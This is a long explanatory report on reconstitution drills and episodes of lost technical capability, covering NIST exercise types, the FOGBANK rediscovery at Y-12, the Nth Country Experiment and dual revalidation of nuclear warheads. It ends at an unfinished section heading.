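# Reconstitution drills and episodes of lost technical capability

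## What counts as a reconstitution drill

Organizations sometimes lose technical abilities when experts retire, a supplier closes, an attacker encrypts the servers, or a machine does a job for so long that nobody remembers how to do it by hand. Reconstitution means regaining the ability to make or run something after losing the people, tools, records or systems behind it. A reconstitution drill is a planned test in which the organizers withhold some of the usual support and people must regain the capability under set rules. Navies, weapons laboratories, grid operators and software developers have all run such drills. Companies that build AI models have reason to consider them too, since it is an open question whether their staff could rebuild the systems that train and run those models without the models' help.

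In 1958 the United States began a three-year voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. Its weapons designers kept working, but they could no longer use real explosions to check the computer programs that predicted how a warhead would behave. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes veterans of those years who recalled that trust in the programs rose as the moratorium went on, especially among younger staff after some of the senior people had left. The laboratories relied on their record until testing resumed, when they ran an underground test to measure how weapons aged as their tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decayed. The designers had severely underestimated the effect, and many of the country's weapons came under doubt.

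In this report, an organization has a capability if specific people, using tools and records they have access to, could now produce a given result to an agreed standard and in a useful time. Having produced it ten years ago is evidence that the organization still can, but that evidence weakens as staff, suppliers and equipment change.

Better evidence comes from episodes, drills and experiments, which differ in what they can prove. An episode is an unplanned loss of capability and the attempt to regain it, as when American weapons plants had to rediscover how to make a warhead material called FOGBANK. Episodes give the best evidence of how long recovery takes under real pressure, because nobody can rehearse them or make their conditions easier. They give much poorer evidence about causes, because nobody can rerun one with a single change, such as the help of one more retired engineer.

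A drill shows that certain people, given certain inputs, regained a capability on a certain date. Applying that result to other staff, a different kind of loss or a later year leads to false assurance, which is confidence based on a drill too narrow, too rehearsed or too old to justify it. An experiment, by contrast, is designed to answer a general question, and its participants need never have had the capability. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, which the National Security Archive (2025) has documented, an American laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb from open literature. The experiment tested what outsiders could do with public knowledge, so it could not show whether the laboratory's own designers had kept their skill.

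### Restore, rebuild, re-derive

"Recovering" something can mean any of three different tasks. For example, a fire might close the kitchen of a bakery known for one rye loaf.

If the owner kept a batch of the dough in a freezer across town, the staff can thaw it and bake. Bringing the loaf back from a working copy like this is called restoring it. It takes a day and almost no understanding of the bread, but it depends entirely on the freezer and on somebody having stocked it.

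If a bakery loses its dough but still has the recipe card, the staff can rebuild the loaf, which means recreating it from source material and instructions. They need ingredients, an oven and someone able to follow the card. The card also has to match what the bakers actually did, including any change they made five years ago and never wrote down.

If the recipe card also burned and the head baker has moved abroad, the remaining staff know only how the loaf looked and tasted. They must re-derive the recipe, which means working it out again without instructions, by baking trial batches until the regular customers accept the result.

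Success at one of these jobs proves little about the others. A bakery that successfully thaws and bakes its frozen dough every month has not tested its recipe card, and a clever baker might re-derive an excellent loaf while the freezer is broken. One advantage of a drill is that the owner can lock the card in a drawer, ask the staff to re-derive the recipe, and then compare their version with the card, which may not survive a real loss.

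### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" argument

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that written records do not fully carry. MacKenzie gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody can put into words. A recipe may say to knead dough until smooth, but a baker needs practice at the bench to know how smooth. Explicit knowledge can be set down in words or symbols, so it can be stored and copied, and it lasts as long as somebody keeps the documents. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person and can die out when the last practitioners leave no successors.

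People may later regain a lost skill, but they cannot do so by copying alone, because no complete set of instructions exists. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint tools, but they cannot be sure whether it is the old skill or a new one that yields similar flints.

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), later reprinted in MacKenzie's book. They argued that, contrary to the usual view, nuclear weapons could in one sense be uninvented. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit part of the knowledge might vanish. A later team could still make new weapons, but even with the old diagrams, documents and surviving weapons, it would have to reinvent much of the craft.

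They offered three bodies of evidence. One is the history of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, which shows that some of the best physicists alive badly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought the theoretical problems needed about three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. The first plan for the laboratory was for about forty people. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered around 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, and partly because tasks that had looked like simple engineering turned out to be very hard.

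For the second body of evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a physicist with the right background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried to write a classified textbook on the craft and had given up. MacKenzie and Spinardi also quote an account of warhead production which says that no documentation had ever been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, and that workers in the plants learned to make up for what was missing. Many designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a motive to stress the role of judgment. But the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny that role, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have gained by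 claiming that their programs were sufficient.

The third body of evidence, the record of other countries, is the most relevant to reconstitution because two of the programs set out to copy an existing bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people at the start, had to explain why he wanted so many, and ended up needing many times that number. Britain's program took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a working manual from memory. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the program employed over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.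 Pakistan also had difficulties later with a design reportedly supplied by China.

These durations are weaker evidence than they look. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged all this and did not estimate a figure from the record. They did use Iraq to test the objection that modern equipment makes the old skills unnecessary. Iraq bought much of what it needed from Western companies and searched the open literature thoroughly, yet it had no weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed one of its reactors in 1981, but a shortage of skilled people also held the program back.

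The main objection is that a later team has advantages the first one lacked. It knows that the goal is achievable. Britain's first nuclear test in 1952, for example, helped persuade the French that they could build a bomb. A later team also knows which approaches worked, so it can skip the rest, and it can read decades of published science. According to the National Security Archive, participants in the Nth Country Experiment said they benefited from knowing that a bomb could be built and from the large literature on explosives and nuclear physics published since 1945. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted the point. They added that related industries, such as civilian nuclear power, keep some of the relevant skills alive, and that three of the four countries that moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States did so faster than it had.

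The objection seriously weakens the idea that forgetting could make disarmament permanent. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider "unmaking" that also includes materials, institutions and the way people talk about the weapons. The objection does much less to weaken the claim that matters for an ordinary organization, that rebuilding from documents takes far more work than the people holding them expect. A company that loses a capability will also know that it once worked, so its drills can tell participants this without making the test easier than a real rebuild.

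### The ladder of exercises

Most of the drills that organizations run come from the more routine tradition of planning for computer failures. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the guidance that federal agencies follow and others may adopt. Its main documents are old but still current. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) covers the plans, and *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) covers how to try them out.

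A tabletop exercise is the simplest test beyond reading through a checklist. A facilitator presents a scenario, such as a fire in the data center, and participants talk through what each of them would do. The discussion can reveal that two people each thought the other would call the supplier, but because nobody touches any equipment, it cannot reveal that the backup tapes are blank.

In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. They might send the emergency notifications, set up replacement machines and follow the written procedures, without disturbing the real service. Grance and colleagues use "test" only for a trial of the equipment itself against numerical measures, such as cutting the power to a system and recording what happens. Many organizations use "test" and "exercise" interchangeably, so a company that says it "tested its recovery plan" may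 only have held a meeting about it.

Near the top of the ladder, simulations come in two forms. In a parallel simulation, staff bring up the recovery system beside the live one. In a full-interruption test, they switch off the real system and must bring it back. Organizations run drills at this level less often because of the danger. *CP-4*, the rule on the subject at Tarleton State University in Texas, calls for a tabletop exercise every year and the full interruption of one high-impact service at least every three years. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, also includes an optional "self-challenge", in which an organization deliberately disrupts its own system. In the catalogue, "reconstitution" has a narrower meaning than it does here: returning a computer system to a known state.

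Organizations judge many of these exercises against a recovery time objective, the longest outage they have decided to accept for a system. NIST ties it to a second figure, the maximum tolerable downtime of the work that the system supports. Each system's objective has to be short enough for the work to resume within that downtime. In an invented example, an office can survive 72 hours without processing invoices, and its computers have recovery time objectives of between 12 and 36 hours. Planners choose both figures, but the actual recovery time can be measured only in a drill or an episode. If an objective assumes that staff will restore from backups, managers can't use it to estimate how long a rebuild would take.

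The ladder therefore ranks drills by realism and leaves out how much has been lost. A team that switches off a live service, with good backups, a complete plan and its most senior engineers in the room, has run a demanding test of restoring. But the upper rungs do not require a team to work with its manuals locked away, as another team might do on a spare machine without disturbing any customers.

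### What the organizers decide

Three choices settle what any drill can show: what the organizers take away, who takes part, and who judges success.

The permitted inputs are the documents, tools, parts and people that the rules allow the team to use. The team should have no access to anything else, but this is hard to ensure. For example, a bakery owner might lock up the recipe card and forget that the apprentice has a photograph of it. Similarly, an "unassisted" test excludes the automation that people normally use for the task, but a baker who kneads by hand may still depend on an oven that controls its own temperature, so each test has to specify exactly what the organizers have switched off.

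A drill's result also applies only to the people who took part. If the organizers choose their best engineers and give them a month's notice, the result may not hold for other engineers or for shorter notice. If they are worried about a wave of retirements, they should exclude veterans from the drill, or record every answer the veterans give and count it as an input. The exact mix of people mattered in Britain's bomb program. Its Los Alamos veterans had worked in many parts of the laboratory but not all of them, and the team had to work out much of the missing practice for itself.

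The choice of judge is the easiest to get wrong, because the people best able to assess the work are often those who did it. When Los Alamos gathered 22 current and retired staff in 1993 to discuss its future, one of them predicted that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially weapons of their own design. Test explosions had given results that nobody could argue away. Where no such test is possible, the organizers need outside judges and a standard set before the work begins, including how closely the new thing must match the old. The Soviet designers regarded their bomb as very close to the American one, with minor differences. It worked when they tested it in 1949, and the differences did not matter for their purposes.

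## FOGBANK: the warhead material that had to be rediscovered

FOGBANK is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it in the 1980s. The government ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled the production facility there, then decided in 2000 that it needed the material again. Y-12 did not make good batches until 2008.

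The main public account of the episode is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified version of a secret audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The audit examined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the country's warheads.

The United States needed new FOGBANK because, after it stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, it began refurbishing its old warheads instead of replacing them with new designs. Refurbishment was meant to make each warhead last another 20 to 30 years. One of the warheads to be refurbished was the W76, which the Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles.

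When the W76 program began in 2000, NNSA had few records of how workers had made FOGBANK, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The only production building left was a pilot plant, with a few machines that could make small quantities for tests. The old warheads still contained the original material.

NNSA ranked FOGBANK among the highest risks of the W76 program from the start. The refurbishment of another warhead, the W87, had recently run about two years late and cost over $300 million more than expected, partly because NNSA was restarting decayed plants and retraining technicians. In its review of the W87 program, NNSA advised staff to demonstrate processes "early and often" and warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

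### Three safeguards

As safeguards, NNSA planned to open a new FOGBANK plant early enough to leave time for mistakes, practise in the pilot plant while the new one was under construction, and develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. It wanted the first refurbished warhead in September 2007, so it set March 2005 as the opening date for the new plant and scheduled the work backward from that date, leaving no slack for delays or extra costs. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so it was out of practice at construction as well as at making FOGBANK. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA imposed stricter ones at a late stage, which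 required installing equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes.

The manager of the W76 program had no authority over the plant's construction because a different office oversaw it. When the March 2005 date passed, the manager took the problem to NNSA's headquarters, which did not resolve it. The plant opened about a year late, and by then half the time planned for relearning the process was gone.

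The pilot plant was the part of the plan closest to a reconstitution drill, because it let staff test whether they could make the process work on a small scale years before the deadline. Trials began in 2000 and stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to the W87 and the B61 bomb, which then had higher priority. In 2004, expecting the new plant to be late, NNSA paid for more trials. These showed that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, and the team adjusted the process. But the team did less pilot work than NNSA had planned and missed chances to learn more before the new plant started up.

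NNSA considered the substitute material in 2000 and dropped it. The Navy strongly preferred FOGBANK because of its record in nuclear tests, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead's nuclear components, did not yet have computer models good enough to show that another material would behave in exactly the same way. These were reasonable grounds for caution, but GAO also found that NNSA was confident it could make FOGBANK because it had done so before, the assumption the W87 review had warned against.

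GAO argued that steady work on the substitute would have told NNSA much earlier whether it was usable, and might have reassured the Navy. That is probably right, although substitutes can fail too. In the B61 refurbishment, NNSA planned to reuse a plastic from the old bombs. After tests showed the plastic did not work properly in some conditions, NNSA tried to develop a better material, which added $11 million to the cost, but could not make one that held the right shape. The program recovered only because the military dropped an outdated requirement, which made the original plastic acceptable again. NNSA no longer made that plastic either, but it could take enough from other B61 bombs it was dismantling.

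### Code Blue and the bill

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of FOGBANK. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. The effort did not succeed in time, so NNSA postponed the first warhead to September 2008. It also revived work on the substitute, which it could now assess with better computer models.

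GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Fixing the FOGBANK production problems cost $22 million, and developing the substitute cost $23 million. The remaining $24 million went to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. Pantex could not begin assembly in September 2007 as planned, but it had to stay ready throughout the 2008 fiscal year, which included keeping up its technicians' skills. Keeping Pantex on standby therefore cost slightly more than repairing the failed process. An organization estimating the cost of a recovery could easily miss this expense, because the people on standby have not lost any capability and take no part in restoring it.

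The $69 million figure for regaining FOGBANK omits the cost of building the new plant and includes $23 million for a substitute material that NNSA later decided it did not need. Some accounts give $92 million, which counts the $23 million twice. A complete figure would be hard to work out, because NNSA kept changing both the number of warheads it planned to refurbish and the way it counted overheads. Its estimate for the whole W76 program was $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2004, $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006.

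The Navy had planned to start replacing old warheads on its submarines in April 2008. By the time of the audit, the scheduled start had slipped to April 2009, and the Navy was replacing aging parts in its existing warheads in the meantime. NNSA kept its original completion date for the whole program by planning to refurbish more warheads each year. That left less room for further problems, and NNSA's production officials warned that they might not manage the faster pace without extra resources.

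### The missing impurity

Los Alamos explained the failed batches in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarizes. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. They worked in a new plant that met modern health and safety requirements, and their modern methods cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the old ones had.

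The purer ingredient produced worse FOGBANK because the finished material needed an impurity that the old cleaning had left behind. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, and had never set a required amount or measured it. After the investigators traced the fault, they worked out how much the process needed, began adding the impurity in a separate step, and monitored its level from then on.

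A bakery might have the same problem after installing a water filter. The recipe accurately lists "water", and the bakers follow it exactly and have withheld nothing they know, but the dough comes out slack because the filter removes minerals that had always strengthened it.

This kind of gap differs from the loss of tacit knowledge because nobody had the knowledge in any form. Y-12 could make good FOGBANK without understanding why the process worked, as long as it kept using the same ingredients and cleaning methods. The knowledge became necessary only when a later team restarted production with different inputs.

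Interviews with retired workers would therefore probably not have revealed the answer, although veterans might have helped to narrow the search. According to the Los Alamos article, some of the new team's failures resembled ones the original makers had seen. Better record-keeping would also have helped less than it might seem, because people document what they believe to be important. Microsoft (2016), in a column for software developers, used FOGBANK to illustrate the limits of documentation. Programmers face a similar problem when a program works only because of an undocumented quirk in another one. Stored samples of the original ingredients, or routine measurements of their composition, would have been more useful in this case, because a later team could have compared old and new ingredients without knowing what to look for.

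Because of the impurity, the pilot plant's value would also have depended on which ingredients its staff used. More trials with ingredients cleaned the old way might have produced good FOGBANK and given NNSA false assurance. Ingredients cleaned the new way could have exposed the fault years earlier, on a small scale and with time to investigate. A drill that tests whether people can still make something should therefore use the supplies they would have to use in a real restart, and its list of permitted inputs should cover raw materials as carefully as documents and experts.

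NNSA set out to rebuild FOGBANK from instructions but had to re-derive one part of the process. The new team came to understand that process better than the people who had run it successfully in the 1980s.

### Lost expertise or bad management

In May 2009 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* that the delays to the W76 appeared to confirm long-standing fears that the weapons complex was losing detailed knowledge of the bombs as its Cold War scientists and engineers retired.

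The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that works to reduce nuclear arsenals, argued instead in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) that GAO's audit showed terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. Two months later, the group's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) made the milder claim that poor planning had done at least as much harm as the shortage of trained staff and modern plants.

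Both readings were relevant to the debate over whether the United States should build new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another group critical of the weapons program, recalls in its post *Curating the Stockpile* that people had cited the loss of FOGBANK to argue that refurbishment would not work in the long run and that the country needed replacement designs. The group took the Los Alamos article as evidence for the opposite view, since NNSA had recovered the material once it gave the work enough emphasis.

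In August 2009 NNSA published a set of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. NNSA denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It blamed the earlier decision to close the plant, which had forced it to create a production capability from scratch, and the normal difficulties of starting up any complex process. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated" the task.

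That denial is hard to reconcile with the Los Alamos account. NNSA can fairly claim to have kept a recipe, since it had some historical records. But when its staff followed a process reconstructed from those records, they got unusable batches, so NNSA did not have the capability to make the material at that point.

The dates support the case against NNSA's management. NNSA estimated that relearning the process would take two years. The new plant opened around the spring of 2006, and by NNSA's account it was making FOGBANK successfully by the spring of 2008, so the estimate was about right. GAO observed that the one-year delay in opening the plant matched the one-year delay to the program almost exactly. If the plant had opened on time, NNSA might well have found and fixed the impurity problem before the deadline.

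The loss of expertise still mattered. NNSA met its two-year estimate only through an emergency effort that drew on the whole weapons complex and on commercial companies, and a plant that had never stopped would not have needed two years of relearning, however badly it was managed. The closure and the departures made a long recovery necessary, and poor planning then left too little time for it. Lost experience may also have caused some of the poor planning, since Y-12 had not built a plant of this kind for three decades.

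### Disagreement over the finish

GAO reported that NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 in September 2008. In February 2009, NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted it into the stockpile. In May, however, an engineer at Pantex told the Los Angeles Times that the warhead was in pieces in a production cell there and that the plant was still waiting for a classified part. A Navy spokesman said that the Navy had received no refurbished W76 warheads.

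In Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis called this embarrassing for NNSA but objected that the newspaper had mixed up two problems. An NNSA spokesman had identified the missing part as the arming, firing and fuzing system, which is unrelated to FOGBANK. Peter Stockton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, cited sources at Pantex and maintained that FOGBANK was still the cause (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). NNSA repeated that Y-12 had shipped its first unit in August 2008. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), Lewis again treated the FOGBANK concerns as resolved, but wrote that NNSA had managed the material's production badly.

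The public evidence tends to support NNSA's explanation of the delay, because a critic of its management accepted that explanation and the contrary account relies on unnamed sources. The evidence goes against NNSA's claim about delivery, because the Navy was the customer and denied having received anything. Measured from 2000, the recovery took about eight years if it ended when good batches of FOGBANK were made, and about nine if it ended when the Navy received a warhead. A company that reports how quickly it recovered from a loss has a similar choice of end points and will be tempted to pick the earliest.

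NNSA judged the new material against the requirements for the old one and declared it "as good as, if not better than, the original product". It could not check this with a nuclear explosion. The Navy's confidence in FOGBANK came from tests of warheads containing the original material, so the new batches had to match the old closely enough for those results to still apply. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reviewed Los Alamos's design work, but this check was only partly independent because both laboratories were part of NNSA's complex, and outsiders largely had to trust NNSA's judgment.

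### Later restarts

NNSA delivered the last refurbished W76 warheads of this program in 2018, but regaining the process had not made production easy. In December 2014 a chemical spill forced workers to evacuate the plant, and Jacobson (2015) reported in *At Oak Ridge* that the plant had stayed shut for three months. Another alarm, in March 2015, was false.

Y-12 has also had to revive other lapsed processes, including one that makes ingots of a depleted uranium-niobium alloy. In October 2020, GAO warned that future weapons programs would face delays if NNSA could not make the ingots at Oak Ridge within three years (Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, *Complicated Restart of Niobium Alloy Production at Y-12*, 2020).

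NNSA faced a similar task with high explosives, which it makes elsewhere. Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, told Congress in March 2020 that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. That 27-year gap was about a decade longer than the one before the new FOGBANK plant opened. In testimony quoted by The War Zone, Bawden cited the FOGBANK delay as a precedent and said NNSA was working to "reconstitute" its explosives capability.

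## The Nth Country Experiment and dual revalidation of warheads

Y-12 had some old records to work from when it restarted FOGBANK, but the young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment had none. The Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives, ran the project from 1964 to 1967 to find out how far a team could get using only published sources. The judges had designed working weapons, so they could compare the team's answer with their own, an unusual advantage in a test of re-derivation.

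The experiment's name comes from intelligence analysts, who had asked which country would be fourth to get the bomb, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. When France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of an "Nth country" instead. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive says that Livermore's reasons for sponsoring the experiment still need research.

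*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) includes an edited transcript of briefings on the project. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer who edited the project's summary report, introduced the briefings. He said that after the Second World War, many people believed that the atomic bomb rested on a secret that could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. Most technical people, he said, thought that understanding was much harder to pass on, but nobody had thoroughly investigated the minimum that a country would need.

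The laboratory limited the experiment to design, leaving out treaties, the production of nuclear material, and all engineering and manufacture. The participants had to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield, or explosive force. The organizers never defined "significant" numerically, saying only that a few such weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

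### Questions in writing

The three participants all received their doctorates in 1964. David Dobson had worked on the decay and magnetism of atomic nuclei, David Pipkorn on solid materials, and Robert Selden on liquid helium. None had training in the main branches of physics that weapons designers use, which was normal for physicists joining Livermore.

The participants could use any unclassified publication they could find. The laboratory still gave them security clearances, because American law treats weapon design information as secret whoever produces it, so their own notes were secret as soon as they wrote them. They could also ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments. Staff could use only information and techniques from the open literature for the experiments, and they shared the results of the calculations but not the computer programs.

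The organizers isolated the participants from the rest of the laboratory and required them to communicate with the overseeing committee in writing. Frank said this was to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert who frowns at a wrong idea tells the team to drop it, perhaps without noticing, and a list of permitted inputs would not include that kind of hint.

Staff could also only answer the participants' questions and carry out their requests. Frank compared this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston, but not that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The organizers recognized that this rule might hinder the work, and that a real country's specialists would volunteer information. The participants later said that finding the right questions had been a major part of the problem.

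The writing rule also created a complete record of the help the participants received, and the laboratory collected the correspondence in a separate secret report. Another document listed what the participants had known about nuclear weapons beforehand and the "possible security leaks" they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. The participants worked inside a weapons laboratory and used its library, so these precautions could not rule out leaks. But the records let reviewers check how much had leaked, which an informal drill would not have done.

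### Three years instead of one

The laboratory planned for one year, because Dobson and Pipkorn had one-year appointments. They began working half time in the spring of 1964. When the year ended without a finished design, the laboratory reappointed them and Selden joined full time. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent post at Livermore. Dobson and Selden completed their final report that December, and the laboratory held its hypothetical test of the design in April 1967.

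"It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden said in the briefing. MacKenzie and Spinardi showed that the experienced leaders of the American, British and Soviet bomb programs had made similar mistakes about their own work.

Dobson and colleagues put the total effort at about three person-years. They reported that the participants spent almost half of it on the final report and other documentation, which leaves little more than one and a half person-years for the design. An organization planning a similar exercise could therefore count this one as three calendar years, three person-years of work, or about half that for the design alone.

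### The verdict

Nobody built the device, but in April 1967 Livermore's test group told the participants to assume that it had exploded and gave them results. The overseeing committee held a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

Dobson and Selden wrote that their design was credible without a real test, although they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, compared the design with the laboratory's own detailed calculations, which used programs the participants had lacked. Two of the participants' figures differed from those calculations, and the reviewers concluded that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted".

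Government censors later removed most of the technical content from the reports, including the main conclusions, so the public does not know how large the disagreement was. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found nothing in the censored summary report to imply that anyone except the participants expected the design to work as planned. He knew of one piece of evidence for success. Decades later, Dobson told a journalist that Frank had taken the two men aside after their last presentation at Livermore and said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein thought this too vague to rely on, and his hunch was that the design would have produced a much smaller explosion, if any.

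Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken the sceptical reading. Frank told the briefing audiences that the experiment's success was unclassified, although almost any further detail was secret. Robert Fulton, a State Department official who had attended an early briefing, told colleagues that the three newcomers had achieved a "workable" design (Fulton (1967), in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*). Livermore's staff evidently believed that the three had succeeded.

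The later documents do not refute Eby and Germain, because a device can explode with great force and still miss its designers' prediction by a wide margin. The participants most likely produced a design that would have worked, but were more certain of its performance than their knowledge justified. Dobson's story also fits poorly with the contemporary record. In his account, the two men learned whether the design would work only after their final briefing at Livermore, which they gave in 1968, but Dobson and colleagues wrote in 1969 that the laboratory had given them the test results in April 1967.

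The assessment also had weaknesses. The laboratory that ran the experiment judged the results itself, and it gave permanent jobs to two of the three participants. It had never defined a "significant yield," so the design had no fixed threshold to meet. However, Eby and Germain did criticize the work in the official report, and they had an independent basis for their criticism in computer programs calibrated partly with data from years of test explosions.

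### What a paper design can prove

During the briefings someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, looking for a proven ability to do independent research, and the three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment shows what very able newcomers could do, but its result may not apply to an average team. Because the laboratory ran it only once, it also doesn't show how likely even an able team would be to succeed.

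The participants also chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945. They admitted that they could have finished the other "much sooner", but they thought the harder type had more potential for later development and found it a more challenging and appealing problem. Eby and Germain called this a logical choice for a scientist, but added that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results than an appealing problem. The three years are therefore a poor estimate of the minimum time. Other drills run the same risk, since capable people will drift toward the interesting version of a task unless the organizers specify what the customer needs and how soon.

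The participants had hindsight and could use one of the world's best-equipped laboratories for calculations, which made the task easier than a real program would be. Other conditions made it harder, especially the silent support staff and the part-time start. The net effect can't be determined, so the experiment's three person-years don't predict how much work another team would need.

The experiment's largest omission was manufacture. Dobson and Selden said in interviews decades later that their report had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from. Wellerstein objected that designing a bomb on paper is very little compared with producing the nuclear material, making the parts and assembling them without dying. The experiment's own documents support this. The design needed three people, but an appendix estimated that the plants for the nuclear material would cost about $60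 million to build, in 1960s money, and about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

The result counts against the strongest version of the argument about tacit knowledge. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague took five years to become useful, yet these three needed only about three years to produce a design that experienced designers took seriously. But they could not judge how confident to be in their own predictions. Wellerstein argues that gaining that confidence is the hardest part of weapons design, and that American and Soviet designers got it from thousands of test explosions. Critics had made the same objection in the 1970s to the "homemade" bomb designs of John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow.

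### A second laboratory re-examines a warhead

Wallace (2018), in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, dates the last of the 1,030 U.S. nuclear tests to September 1992. After that, the professionals had to judge each warhead as it aged without being able to explode one.

Official figures could make these judgments look firmer than they were. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001) explained in *FY 2000 Report to Congress* that formal reliability reports had always assumed the nuclear parts to be 100 percent reliable. A weapon's reported reliability therefore covered only its other parts, up to the moment of detonation. The panel warned that readers who did not know this could have misplaced confidence.

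Unlike most organizations, the United States had a second team of experts who had not designed the warhead in question. The government had founded Livermore to compete with Los Alamos, and the two laboratories were real rivals. In an article published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a Livermore scientist of the 1980s jokes, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

In 1996 and 1997 the weapons program used this rivalry in an exercise called dual revalidation, starting with the W76, a submarine warhead whose refurbishment was later delayed by FOGBANK. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes two teams working separately to decide whether the warhead still met its military requirements. One team came from Los Alamos, which designed the warhead, and the New Mexico site of Sandia, the laboratory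 that engineers the non-nuclear parts. The other came from Livermore and Sandia's California site.

Each team had to study the warhead's design, test history and years of inspection results in depth to find parts that the coming refurbishment would have to modify or upgrade. The teams were not fully independent, because both Sandia teams drew their component specialists mainly from New Mexico. The second opinion on those components therefore came partly from the same group as the first.

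The National Academies' account does not list the defects that the teams found. It describes the exercise as an input to the refurbishment and a source of lessons for later reviews. The Navy also had a considerable part in deciding the refurbishment's final scope. The weapons program later replaced dual revalidation with smaller, less formal reviews that were considered less cumbersome.

In 1999 a panel that Congress had created to examine the stockpile still called for "a more efficient form of Dual Revalidation." It considered this and the archiving of test data urgent priorities because the workforce was aging (Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999), in *FY 1999 Report*). It makes sense to do both, because a second team that has to reconstruct why a warhead works discovers which records are missing or unclear while the original designers are still there to ask, and archivists who only store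 the records may miss those gaps.

Dual revalidation could not have found every problem, because a review of designs, test records and inspections might show that a material was important to a warhead but does not require a plant to make it again. The W76 went through the most thorough independent review of its time, but in 2000 the program still did not know that Y-12's records left out a necessary impurity in FOGBANK.

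### Annual assessments, red teams and dual validation teams

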